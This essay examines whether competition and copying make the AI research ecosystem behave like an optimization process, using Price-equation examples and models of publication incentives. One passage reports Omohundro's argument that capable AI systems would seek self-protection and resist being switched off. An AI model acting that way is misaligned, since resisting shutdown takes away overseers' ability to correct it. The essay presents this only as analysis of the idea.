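# The AI research ecosystem as an optimization process: does it have drives of its own?

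## The claim and the ideas behind it

The AI research ecosystem is the set of companies, academic groups, funders, publishers, benchmark makers, regulators and users whose interactions determine which AI research people do and which results last. Several writers on AI risk argue that competition and copying within this set push AI development in particular directions, regardless of what the people in it intend. Some go further and describe the ecosystem as if it had drives of its own.

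A case from 2026 shows why the idea appeals to people close to the work. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, the firms that develop the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on the prospect of AI systems that automate AI research. The statement says that the world may need more time, but that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but does not call for one. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, who have about as much say over the pace as anyone. Competition may be preventing them from slowing down, or they may be able to slow down and prefer not to. Their signing is consistent with both explanations, and much of the difficulty of the subject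 lies in finding evidence that distinguishes them.

### The participants and what they reward

Frontier companies reward staff for work that makes the next model more capable or easier to sell. Their investors pay for growth and the prospect of a lead. Public funders and foundations fund proposals that reviewers find promising. University hiring and promotion committees look at publications and citations, and conferences and journals prefer papers that report something new and a measured improvement. Benchmark makers publish shared tasks and scoring rules for comparing AI systems, which rewards whatever raises the score. Users reward a model by coming back to it. Regulators mostly discourage some kinds of development or release by making them harder or more expensive.

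These rewards reinforce one another. A high benchmark score helps a paper get accepted, and the paper helps its author get a job. The new employer cites the score to customers and investors, whose money buys the computing power for the next model. No one involved sets the overall direction, even though they all make their own choices, often carefully.

### What an optimization process is

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimization without assuming a designer. Nearly all the ways to arrange the atoms of a car, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, observes, do not produce a car, so a working car is evidence of something that can hit very small targets. To measure how small, rank all possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the outcome that occurred, and compare that number with the total:

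optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

A one-in-a-million result represents about 20 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky preferred "optimization process" to "optimizer" because he wanted to include natural selection, and because producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, not just a single mind.

This measure is hard to apply to a research field because it requires a preference ranking. A chess program has an obvious one, but a field has none that anyone can consult. If an observer infers the ranking from the results, any result will look like a success. Yudkowsky addresses this problem in a companion post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he allows talk of goals only if it predicts events better than a plainer description does. If a coin always lands heads, it adds nothing to say that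 the coin wants to. He also excludes processes that go in circles, as when gene variant B replaces A, C replaces B, and A then replaces C. A research field that only cycled through fashions would be excluded for the same reason.

Alex Flint, who writes on the theory of AI safety, defines an optimizing system without the preference ranking. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) describes it as a system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. One example is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeated small corrections. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, it still arrives at the same answer. A growing tree also qualifies, because it still grows to full size after losing a branch, though its final shape is different. Billiard balls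 in motion do not qualify, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge has given it.

The tree is the most useful of these comparisons for a research field. When a robot moves a vase, one part of the system optimizes another. Flint argues that a tree has no such division, and that people who look for a central intention in it are projecting their understanding of themselves onto the world. He also asks how easily a small intervention could point a system at a different target. Changing a few memory cells would be enough to redirect the robot, but redirecting the tree would require changing the DNA in every cell at once.

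From here on, an optimization process means one that moves a system towards a small set of outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances, which is close to Flint's definition. One can look for such a process without knowing anybody's preferences. But the definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, and Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. Calling the AI research ecosystem an optimization process is therefore rather uninformative until someone specifies which outcomes it moves towards and which disturbances it can withstand.

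### How selection produces a direction

Such a process can rest on planning, as when a building crew repairs a wall that fell down overnight. It can also rest on selection, which needs no plan. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes the result as perhaps the most commonly cited formulation:

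1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Differential success: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
3. Inheritance: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

The list includes neither genes nor scarcity. Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, noted that cultural inheritance would serve just as well as genetic inheritance. And if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total. A research method's offspring are the later projects that copy it, and its fitness is the number of those copies, not its merit.

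An invented example shows how these conditions can produce a result that nobody intended. Suppose that a hundred teams train models with a piece of shared software that exists in two versions. One version keeps a full record of each training run, which slows the work, so a team using it finishes four runs in the time a team using the lean version finishes five. Ten teams start with the lean version. Every season, each team begins a new project by copying the software from a finished run picked at random, without considering record-keeping. Since each lean team leaves five runs to copy for every four that a record-keeping team leaves, the ratio of lean teams to record-keeping teams grows by a quarter each season, on average. About half the teams use the lean version after ten seasons, and about nine in ten use it after twenty.

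Nobody in this story wanted fewer records or compared the two versions. Yet someone who saw only the result might well conclude that the teams had deliberately decided that records were not worth the time.

The drift can be stopped. If one in ten of the teams about to copy the lean version decides to use the other instead, the lean version levels off at half the population. If one in five does, it gradually disappears. Selection and deliberate choice can act on the same population at once, and which prevails depends on their relative strength.

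The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several exceptions to Lewontin's conditions. A population can satisfy all three and not change, because selection is holding several variants in balance. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, two variants have the same average number of offspring, but one reproduces twice as fast and so spreads anyway. The entry also reports the objection that claims about selection are arbitrary unless one first defines the population. This objection matters for AI because selection may be strong in one part of the ecosystem and hardly present in another. Thousands of papers copy methods from one another, which looks like a population with inheritance, but there are few frontier companies, and it is much less clear what would count as a company's offspring.

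Selection also acts on whatever decides success, which is often only a stand-in for what people care about. A measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about British monetary policy in the 1970s. A measure usually tracks the real aim in ordinary cases, but pressure on the measure favours everything that raises it, including things that do nothing for the aim or damage it. In the software example, the number of finished runs may have been a fair sign of a productive team until copying rewarded it at the expense of the records. Goodhart's law does not depend on selection, since one person who sets out to beat a test can cause the same divergence.

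### Where the idea came from

The idea that a pattern can look designed without anyone having designed it is much older than AI. In 1776, Adam Smith described a merchant who seeks only his own gain but is led by an "invisible hand" to serve a public end. The philosopher Robert Nozick later used the term "invisible-hand explanation" for any account of how a pattern that looks planned arises from the actions of people who had no such plan. This kind of explanation works equally well when the unintended result is harmful.

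The word "drive" comes from a different source, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who introduced it in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", and in a conference talk. In the talk's transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system will try to protect itself, preserve its goals and acquire resources. Even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he explains that he chose the word because, like the drives of animals, these are "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them".

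Omohundro's argument starts from a single system that has a goal and can reason about how to reach it. A research field is not such a system, so the argument does not transfer to it, but the idea of a default tendency that appears in very different cases does. Applied to the ecosystem, a drive is a direction of change that persists across different participants and aims, and the word alone does not imply a mind or a wish. Omohundro also touches on competition in his talk. He argues that rivals benefit from an agent's irrational habits, so markets and evolution tend to remove those habits, but only the ones that a competitor is exploiting at the time, whereas a machine that examined its own design could anticipate weaknesses that no rival had yet found.

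The blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) focuses on competition. It describes cases, such as arms races and polluted lakes, in which everyone would prefer a different arrangement but nobody can bring it about alone. Alexander uses Moloch, a devouring god taken from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, as a figure of speech to emphasise that nobody is in charge of such a system. In these cases, people competing over one thing get a chance to do better at it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance pull ahead, and the others follow or drop out. In the end nobody has an advantage any more, and the thing they gave up is gone. Alexander lists four things that restrain this process: spare resources, physical limits, competition that happens to reward what people want, and coordination. He fears that technology will weaken most of them.

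The essay covers two distinct mechanisms. In some of its cases, those who refuse to compete die out or go bankrupt, which is selection. In others, they survive but do not benefit from refusing.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic. It suggests that much of his pessimism depends on an apparent assumption that people are wholly selfish, and that even 95% selfishness would change the outcome. In the software example, if one team in twenty declines the lean version, this stops it from spreading only when its advantage is about 5% or less. If the advantage were 25%, the same reluctance would slow the spread, but most teams would still end up using the lean version. The dispute therefore depends partly on the size of the competitive advantage, which neither side can settle in general terms.

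Writers on AI adopted the pattern and sometimes the name. *"Moloch's Bargain"?*, a post on the blog Language Log, traces the title of El and Zou's 2025 paper on language models that compete for audiences back to Alexander. Dan Hendrycks has argued that selection will favour undesirable traits in AI systems themselves, and Andrew Critch has described processes that keep running regardless of which agents fill the roles. An online essay, *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, fits planning and selection together by treating firms, markets and evolution as nested optimization processes, so a company can plan its own research while a market, which does no planning, determines whether the company survives.

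### Three claims and three tests

People who say an ecosystem has drives often shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that people respond to incentives, so researchers write the kind of paper that conferences accept and companies build what customers buy. Almost no one disputes this, and it leaves people a good deal of freedom, since those who stop caring about a reward can change course.

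The selection claim is that the field moves in a direction that doesn't depend on what its members intend. Members who refuse to follow that direction leave fewer successors, attract fewer imitators or lose their funding, so those who do follow it make up a growing share of the field.

The agency claim is that the ecosystem behaves like an agent with goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which is about groups of interacting AI systems, lists selection pressures and emergent agency as separate risk factors. Emergent agency there means new goals or capabilities that arise from a combination of harmless parts. One of Flint's comparisons illustrates the additional evidence the agency claim needs. A ball rolling down a valley stops at a barrier, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom lifts it over. To support the agency claim, one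 would have to show that the ecosystem reached the same end by a new route after someone had closed the old one, and that this was more than many separate people each finding their own way around.

To get from the incentive claim to the selection claim, it helps to put three tests to any supposed drive.

The replacement test is whether the direction persists when other people take over. In the software example, the lean version would still spread if every programmer were replaced. But new researchers have usually trained under the old ones, and if they share their convictions, the direction's persistence is only weak evidence that the ecosystem has a drive of its own.

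The intention test is whether the ecosystem keeps its direction when participants want a different one. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say they are in this situation. But stating a wish is easy, and a participant who acted on it and fell behind as a result would be better evidence.

The reward test is whether the direction changes when the rules of reward change. If the teams in the example copied only from runs with a complete record, the lean version would disappear within a season. If the direction stays the same under new rules, the result is harder to interpret. The direction may never have depended on the reward, for instance because the favoured method works better and everyone who tries it finds this out. Or the new rules may not have changed the reward that mattered.

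A direction that passed all three tests would be a drive in the sense given above, but that would not support the agency claim. The ball in the valley also passes them, though it is not an agent. Any ball will roll down without having to want to, and will roll elsewhere if someone tilts the ground.

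## Telling selection apart from deliberate choice

In the invented software example, the record-keeping version became less common because lean teams left more runs for others to copy. Record-keeping could also have declined without that difference. Suppose all hundred teams start with full records and are copied equally often, but each team drops a little of the record-keeping from whatever it copies because programmers find it tedious. The average amount of record-keeping would fall in much the same way, although no version had outcompeted another.

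This second process is transmission bias, a consistent change that people make while they copy something. The change can be careless, like forgetting, or deliberate, like an engineer's improvement. If records disappear because of selection, a team that keeps its records has fewer imitators. If they disappear because of transmission bias, the team is at no disadvantage for keeping them, so persuading programmers might be enough to save the records.

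### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory, published an equation that divides any change in a population's average into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from everything else. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to culture in this form:

mean(w) · Δmean(z) = cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

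- z is the trait of interest, expressed as a number for each member of the population. Mean(z) is its average among the ancestors, and Δmean(z) is the average among the descendants minus the average among the ancestors.
- w is an ancestor's fitness, the number of descendants that copy it, and mean(w) is the average fitness.
- cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive if ancestors with more of the trait tend to have more descendants, and negative if they tend to have fewer. This is the selection term.
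- Δz is the difference between a descendant's trait and that of the ancestor it copied. To get E_w(Δz), multiply each ancestor's fitness by the average difference among its descendants, then take the average over all ancestors. This is the transmission term.

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from definitions alone. An ancestor with trait value z contributes w descendants whose trait averages z + Δz, so mean(w) times the average trait of all descendants equals mean(w·z) + mean(w·Δz). Subtracting mean(w)·mean(z) from both sides gives the equation.

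Four imaginary AI companies devote 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of their effort to safety. Four new companies then start up, each modelled on one of the old ones. The most cautious company has no imitators, the next two have one each, and the least cautious has two. The old companies' average safety effort is 25 per cent. Their average fitness, measured by number of imitators, is 1, so the left side of the equation is the change in average safety effort.

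Multiplying each company's effort by its number of imitators gives 0, 30, 20 and 20, which average 17.5. Subtracting 25, the product of the average effort and the average number of imitators, gives a covariance of −7.5. If the imitators copy exactly, selection alone lowers the average effort from 25 to 17.5 per cent. If every imitator's effort is 5 points higher than that of the company it copies, the transmission term is +5 and the average still falls, to 22.5. If every imitator's effort is 10 points higher, the average rises to 27.5. An observer who saw only that rise might infer that the industry rewards safety work, although the company that did the most had no imitators.

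The two terms also differ in that only selection needs variety among the companies. Gardner shows that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. In the example the variance is 125 and the slope is −0.06, so ten extra points of effort go with 0.6 fewer imitators. After one round the variance falls to about 69, because the most cautious company has left no successor. If the slope stayed the same, the next round of selection would lower the average by only about 4 points, and imitators who each added 5 points would now raise it. Selection would stop if the companies were identical, though deliberate change could continue.

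### One trend with three possible causes

Nettle uses computer simulations to show that a trend is weak evidence of its cause. Each simulation follows 1,000 singers over 20 generations, and every new singer learns from five singers of the previous generation. The simulations track the entropy of songs, which measures how hard it is to predict the next note. Songs with low entropy are easier to learn and sing, so a fall in entropy looks like an improvement in design.

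In the first simulation, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, and learners on average reproduce what they hear, so selection alone causes the fall in average entropy. In the second, learners choose their teachers at random, so there is no selection, but they forget some of the surprising details and fill the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, complex songs bring prestige and attract more learners, so selection favours complexity, but learners simplify the songs more than selection complicates them. The three graphs of average entropy look almost identical.

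Biologists can usually infer selection from a trend because the machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA encodes, so the transmission term in genetics is, with a few exceptions, about zero. People usually copy things for some further purpose, which leads them to alter what they copy. Nettle cites experiments in which each participant reproduces the previous participant's version of a story, a rhythm or an artificial language. Every version has exactly one descendant, which rules out selection, yet regular grammar and familiar rhythms emerge within a few steps.

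Nettle suspects that transmission explains more of culture than selection does, but the evidence is mixed. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) discusses two experiments by Eriksson and Coultas on disgusting stories. When participants had to retell a story, the disgusting parts survived better than the rest. When they could only choose which stories to pass on, without changing them, the less disgusting material disappeared completely, so selection seems to have been the stronger force there.

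Theory has not settled the matter either. Henrich and Boyd modelled people whose ideas about the moon drift towards one of two extremes, that it is a being with intentions or that it is a big rock. In their model, if one of these views attracts even slightly more learners, everyone ends up holding it, however strong the pull of the other. Claidière and Sperber replied that this happens only if selection favours a view exactly at one of the extremes. If the view that attracts the most learners lies somewhere in between, the population still settles at an extreme. They also found that when the pull of the extremes is probabilistic, both selection and that pull affect the outcome. Acerbi and Mesoudi find the reply more convincing, but think the relative strength of the two forces should be measured case by case.

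### How engineers change what they copy

The transmission term is likely to be large in AI research because engineers redesign what they copy. Students of cultural evolution call this guided variation: people modify what they have learned, by trial and error or by reasoning, and then pass on the modified version. Acerbi and Mesoudi stress that this is unlike selection, since it changes the variants themselves and not merely how common they are. (Their term "biased transmission" refers to preferences about what to copy, which count as selection here.)

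A.X K2, a language model from the South Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom, shows both selection and deliberate choice. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the engineers adopted two methods from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One is a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate parts of a text to one another. The other limits the model to attending to 2,048 positions in a long text at a time. The engineers skipped a preliminary training stage for the second method, which saved computing power with little loss of quality. They also removed a stabilising scheme used in their previous model, after a trial on a smaller model indicated that a newer technique made it unnecessary.

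A.X K2 uses methods copied from DeepSeek, which is selection if others copy the alternatives less often. The shortened training and the discarded scheme are guided variation, and anyone who copies A.X K2 will inherit them. This model is not unusual. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that changes among models on the sharing site Hugging Face are so fast and directed that two adaptations of the same model tend to resemble each other more than they resemble their parent.

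Change in a consistent direction isn't always improvement. *Culture without copying or selection* distinguishes guided variation from "convergent transformation", in which some alterations are just more likely than others. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, gives the example of a photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. Copies of copies eventually turn black, and after that the machine seems to copy perfectly. Similarly, a practice that looks the same in every AI company may be stable because companies copy it faithfully, or because their alterations all led to it and then stopped.

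Even when the transmission term is large, engineers may not be free to choose the direction. They may all make the same kind of change because their employers pay for it, and their replacements would then do the same. Such a direction would pass the replacement test without any selection, which supports the incentive claim but not the selection claim. Today's habits of redesign may also result from earlier selection, if the companies that survived were those whose engineers put speed first. Nettle makes the corresponding point about culture, where past genetic selection shaped the mental biases that alter songs and stories.

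### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation describes a change that has already happened and does not predict the next one. In the company example, both the slope and the size of the imitators' additions could differ a year later. Critics have compared the equation to the footballers' joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. On this view, the equation is useful because it defines selection, and predictions require a model of the particular case.

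It does not identify causes either. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) shows that the same algebra underlies the standard ways of splitting a wage gap in economics and a difference in death rates in demography. In each case the split is only descriptive until someone adds a what-if comparison that specifies what to hold constant. The covariance of −7.5 would be the same whether safety work deterred imitators or the less cautious companies happened to be smaller and easier to copy. To attribute the covariance to safety work, one would need to know how many imitators the same companies would have had if they had done less of it.

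A study of real organisations illustrates these difficulties. In *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022) followed 14,859 communities of Minecraft players over two years. Administrators install small programs that enforce rules, and the researchers tracked the share of each community's rules that strengthened administrators' control. Communities with a larger share of these rules tended to gain members, so selection favoured the rules, while all other forces combined pushed their share down, as in Nettle's third simulation. But growth may have led communities to adopt more of these rules, rather than the rules causing growth. The researchers also had no record of who had copied whom, so they estimated the two forces from changes in the averages and variety of rules across 23 points in time.

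AI research would be even harder to analyse this way. Two research groups that comment on each other's drafts are both ancestor and descendant, and a paper that draws a little on fifty others has no clear parent. The answer also depends on what one counts. Suppose a company runs three safety tests and its imitator adopts two of them unchanged. If one counts companies, the imitator has altered what it copied, which is transmission bias, but if one counts tests, two have survived and one has not, which is selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi see no uniquely correct unit, so anyone who claims that selection is at work in AI should at least specify what is being selected.

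### When few designs work

Convergence has a third possible explanation that requires neither selection nor a shared habit of copying. A fitness landscape maps each possible design to how well it succeeds, with better designs at higher points. If the landscape has only a few high peaks, people who search independently and keep whatever works will tend to arrive at the same designs. New engineers would arrive at them too, whatever their convictions, so the direction would pass the replacement test.

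The Price equation has no separate term for a landscape. A landscape can act through selection, if people copy the better designs more often, or through transmission, if engineers improve the designs they copy. This form of the equation doesn't cover designs invented from scratch, because they have no ancestors.

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, argues that such a landscape has shaped AI. From 161 papers, Spiro compiled 935 ablation experiments, in which researchers removed or altered one component of a model and measured the effect on its performance. Of the 568 that removed a component completely, 68 per cent harmed performance, 19 per cent were neutral and 13 per cent were beneficial. Spiro puts the beneficial share of mutations in living organisms at 1 to 6 per cent, but the distribution of effects has a similar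 shape, with a long tail of severe losses. Spiro also lists 14 features, including attention, that different groups invented independently three to five times. Spiro concludes that the landscape determines these patterns, whether the search is blind or deliberate.

That inference goes well beyond the data. Removing a component differs from a mutation, which arises in reproduction. Researchers usually remove a component from a finished design to show that it was worth including. One would expect most removals to harm any competently engineered system, whatever the shape of the fitness landscape.

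The 13 per cent figure is also fragile. Spiro takes it to measure the advantage of deliberate over blind search. But none of the 140 experiments Spiro collected by hand was beneficial, compared with 15.3 per cent of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. Spiro attributes the difference to the hand-collected set containing only removals, while the other set also included substitutions that improved performance. That cannot explain the 13 per cent figure, which covers only removals.

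Spiro had data on individual mutations for only two of the biological cases and generated the other samples from published summary statistics. The match in shape therefore partly reflects the curves chosen for the reconstruction. Spiro acknowledges this and relies mainly on proportions and fitted parameters. One fitted parameter describes how harmful effects divide between mild and severe. Spiro describes the AI value of 0.65 as within the biological range, but gives that range as 0.2 to 0.6.

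Spiro also considers whether any modular machine would show the same pattern. Removing random parts from a Boeing 737 might, and deliberately introducing faults into software does produce a similarly lopsided distribution. Spiro answers that modularity alone would not predict repeated invention, which is the most relevant evidence for a landscape. But AI researchers, unlike separate biological lineages, can read one another's work, so Spiro treats the counts of separate inventions as upper bounds. Attention still has four origins when counting only those from different fields with no shared authors, though someone could have picked up the idea at a conference.

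Even with perfect data, the study would not measure selection, because its "fitness effect" is a change in performance. Fitness in the Price equation is the number of descendants, and a component can improve performance without anyone copying it.

Language model designs have converged more at some levels of detail than at others. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* how similar in structure recent models remain to OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a later count of 138 entries in a gallery of model designs, Raschka lists only one without any self-attention, the form of attention that relates parts of the same text. Among the others, 96 use one family of attention methods, 36 use another, and 23 combine attention with layers of a different kind, with some entries counted in more than one category. Many entries are versions of the same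 developer's model, so the gallery represents far fewer than 138 independent choices. Self-attention may be nearly universal because little else works as well, or because most developers started from designs that already had it. Finding out would require developing an alternative with comparable effort and money, which is harder to justify when almost everyone else uses attention.

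## Publication and careers

Universities tend to hire and promote people who publish a lot. If careless methods produce more papers than careful ones, the people who get the jobs will on average be less careful, and they will train the next generation. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) built a simulation to test whether this selection alone could lower standards. They had the behavioural and biomedical sciences in mind rather than AI.

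### A model in which nobody cheats

The model follows 100 laboratories, which differ in three traits:

- Power, W, is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis under test is true. It covers the whole research process, including how people interpret their data.
- Effort, e, is the care a laboratory takes, on a scale from 1 to 100.
- The replication rate, r, is the share of its studies that repeat a published result.

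A laboratory could reach perfect power by declaring every hypothesis confirmed, but it would then confirm all the false ones too. Only effort prevents this. The false-positive rate α, the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

All laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Effort takes time, so in each round a laboratory begins a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. For a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses at the starting power, these rules work out as follows:

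| Effort | False-positive rate | Studies per 100 rounds | Papers per 100 rounds | False share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62.5 | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 76.5 | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 88% |

In the model, a laboratory that makes the minimum effort publishes almost nine times as much as one at the starting level of effort. It runs only 1.6 times as many studies, so speed explains little of the difference. Most of the advantage comes from false positives, which the model's journals cannot tell from real discoveries.

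After each round, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most points, chiefly from publications, becomes the parent of a new laboratory. The new laboratory copies its parent's traits, with an occasional small random change. Nobody in the model cheats or changes methods to get ahead. The random changes are as likely to raise a trait as to lower it, so the transmission term of the Price equation is close to zero, except at the ends of the scale, and a lasting trend has to come from selection.

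Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of their model 50 times for a million rounds. When they held effort constant and let power vary, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so every study confirmed its hypothesis. They considered this unrealistic because no real laboratory could get away with it, so they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort vary instead. Effort fell, and false discoveries came to dominate the literature.

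Replication did not prevent the decline, even on generous terms. Journals published every replication, and each earned half a point, compared with one point for a new result. A laboratory gained a tenth of a point if its finding held up and lost 100 points if it failed to replicate. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, when half of all studies were replications.

To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath compared careful and careless laboratories whose traits could not change. With enough replication, the careful ones scored better on average, but the highest scores went to careless laboratories that were lucky enough never to have a finding fail. Since the parent is the highest scorer of ten laboratories, selection depends mostly on the top scores, not the average. Replication's failure to favor careful laboratories therefore depends on how steeply career rewards rise for the top scorers.

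### The code and the evidence

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description without looking at the original code. Smaldino and McElreath joined the project only later, to discuss the results. The new version reproduced four of the five results figures. The fifth showed what happened when laboratories could pass on their replication rate. Replication rose slowly to about 8 per cent of studies in the original, but in the new version it rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent after some 730,000 rounds and then fell.

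The cause was a coding error. The original program always used the starting replication rate of 1 per cent, whatever rate a laboratory had inherited, so the inherited rate drifted without affecting any laboratory's success. Replication surged in the corrected version because it initially earned more. At the starting effort, a study of a new hypothesis has a one-in-eight chance of earning a point, whereas a replication always earns half a point. Once effort is so low that most new hypotheses appear to be confirmed, studying them earns more than replication. Effort still ended up near its minimum, with a false-positive rate of about 0.67, so the original conclusion holds. But the correction makes replication look slightly worse as a remedy, because careless replication was part of what selection favoured as effort fell.

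Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the problem in real research by combining 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. Statistical power, which is narrower than power in their model, is the probability that a test detects a real effect. Studies with low power are cheap because they need fewer participants, and methodologists have urged psychologists since 1962 to increase power. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Average power showed no sign of rising over six decades.

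This fits the view that advice achieves little while the incentives stay the same. But the model predicts a decline, and a flat line could also mean that students learn their teachers' habits, or that researchers knowingly choose cheap studies. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture of these causes and call the evidence persuasive but not conclusive. They have firmer evidence that researchers compete on output. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research organisation CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. These figures don't show that the most productive candidates were the least careful.

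### When competition favours careful work

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, obtained a different result by changing what effort does. In the earlier model all laboratories draw their hypotheses from the same bag, however careful they are. Stewart and Plotkin assume that effort also goes into reading the literature and developing theory, which helps a laboratory pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true:

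P(T) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

Here P(T) is the probability that a chosen hypothesis is true. It equals b₀ at minimum effort and approaches b₁ as effort grows. In the main simulation, b₀ was 1 per cent and b₁ was 25 per cent. Effort then rose, and false positives fell almost to the lowest rate the field's methods allowed, without any replication.

This outcome requires careless laboratories to end up with worse hypotheses. When every laboratory could draw on the 25 per cent hypotheses without working for them, effort collapsed as before. If hypothesis quality depends on effort, a laboratory that cuts corners tests more false ideas, and as long as it still checks them fairly well, more of its studies come out negative and go unpublished. The disagreement between the two models therefore depends on whether a small reduction in effort leads to more publishable results or fewer. Neither pair of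 researchers measured this in a real field.

With the values above and no replication, the good outcome required methods that could bring false positives down to about 8 per cent or less. Imposing replication as a fixed policy made the good outcome easier to reach in many cases. The bad outcome also remained stable throughout, so a field's starting point could determine where it ended up.

A further weakness of the model, which follows from its formulas, is that nothing in it stops a laboratory from giving up checking altogether. A laboratory that makes no effort and declares everything confirmed gets a paper out of every study, while a careful one gets a paper out of fewer than a third of its studies and takes longer over each. Careful laboratories stay competitive only because effort changes in small steps and a slightly careless laboratory does worse than a careful one. In reality, reviewers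 might notice that a laboratory confirmed everything it tested.

### What funders can change

Funders might be able to offset the effect even if hiring committees keep counting papers. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) extended the 2016 model to test this in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*. In the new version, laboratories need grants to run studies, but the laboratory with the most papers in a random group of ten still founds the next one. Each laboratory has its own false-positive rate, which starts at 5 per cent. For simplicity, the model leaves out the extra time that rigour takes, which makes reform look easier than it otherwise would.

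Some reformers want funders to award grants by lottery to save time and reduce bias. In the model, a pure lottery slowed the decline but ended no better than giving the money to whoever had published most. A lottery treats careful and careless laboratories alike, so it cannot counteract hiring that favours the careless. Giving every grant to the most rigorous applicant worked well when grants were small and laboratories had to keep applying. Very large grants weakened the effect because early winners could publish for a long time without applying again.

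A modified lottery, which first excludes the least rigorous applicants, also worked, even with a lenient threshold. Excluding only laboratories with false-positive rates of at least 30 per cent often reduced the proportion of false findings in the published literature by 60 per cent, compared with a pure lottery or funding by publication record. Reserving about a fifth of grants for the most rigorous laboratories and awarding the rest at random also helped.

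Two other popular reforms did little on their own. Publishing negative results helped only if journals published them almost as readily as positive ones, and peer review helped only if reviewers caught nearly every error. Strict reviewers kept many false findings out of print, but they improved the laboratories less than the journals, because laboratories that produced many positive results still published more papers and left more successors. If review later became less strict, the published record could quickly get worse.

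In these models the decline passes all three tests for a drive. It continues as new laboratories replace old ones, it happens without anyone wanting it, and it changes direction when funders reward something else. But this shows only that selection could produce such a decline. The proposed remedy also requires funders to know how rigorous each laboratory is, which is hard to judge, and Smaldino and colleagues warn that people would learn to game any automated assessment.

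### How far this applies to machine learning

Machine learning may be less vulnerable than psychology. Researchers often share their code, and re-running a program is usually cheaper than repeating an experiment with new participants. Methods also spread when others try them. Engineers at SK Telecom, for example, tested a technique on a smaller model before they changed their design. A method that fails such trials will probably gain few users, even if many papers praise it. Success then depends on whether a method works, which gives careful laboratories an advantage that the 2016 model leaves out.

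Still, re-running code on the same data mostly confirms that the program produces the reported number. It doesn't show that the improvement would hold on other data, or that the researchers tuned the rival method as carefully as their own. Smaldino and colleagues point out that even when journals require data and code, sharing them doesn't guarantee that anyone can reproduce the analysis. Reviewers who expect top scores also put pressure on researchers.

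Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, and their papers affect their careers. In a post on its 2027 submission rules, ICLR, one of the main conferences, lists helping institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power among the purposes of peer review. Its chairs write that competition for jobs makes newcomers and many established researchers feel pressure to use AI tools to produce far more papers than the conference can review. They describe people knowingly responding to a reward, which supports the incentive claim. The selection claim further requires that laboratories with lower standards place more of their students or attract more imitators.

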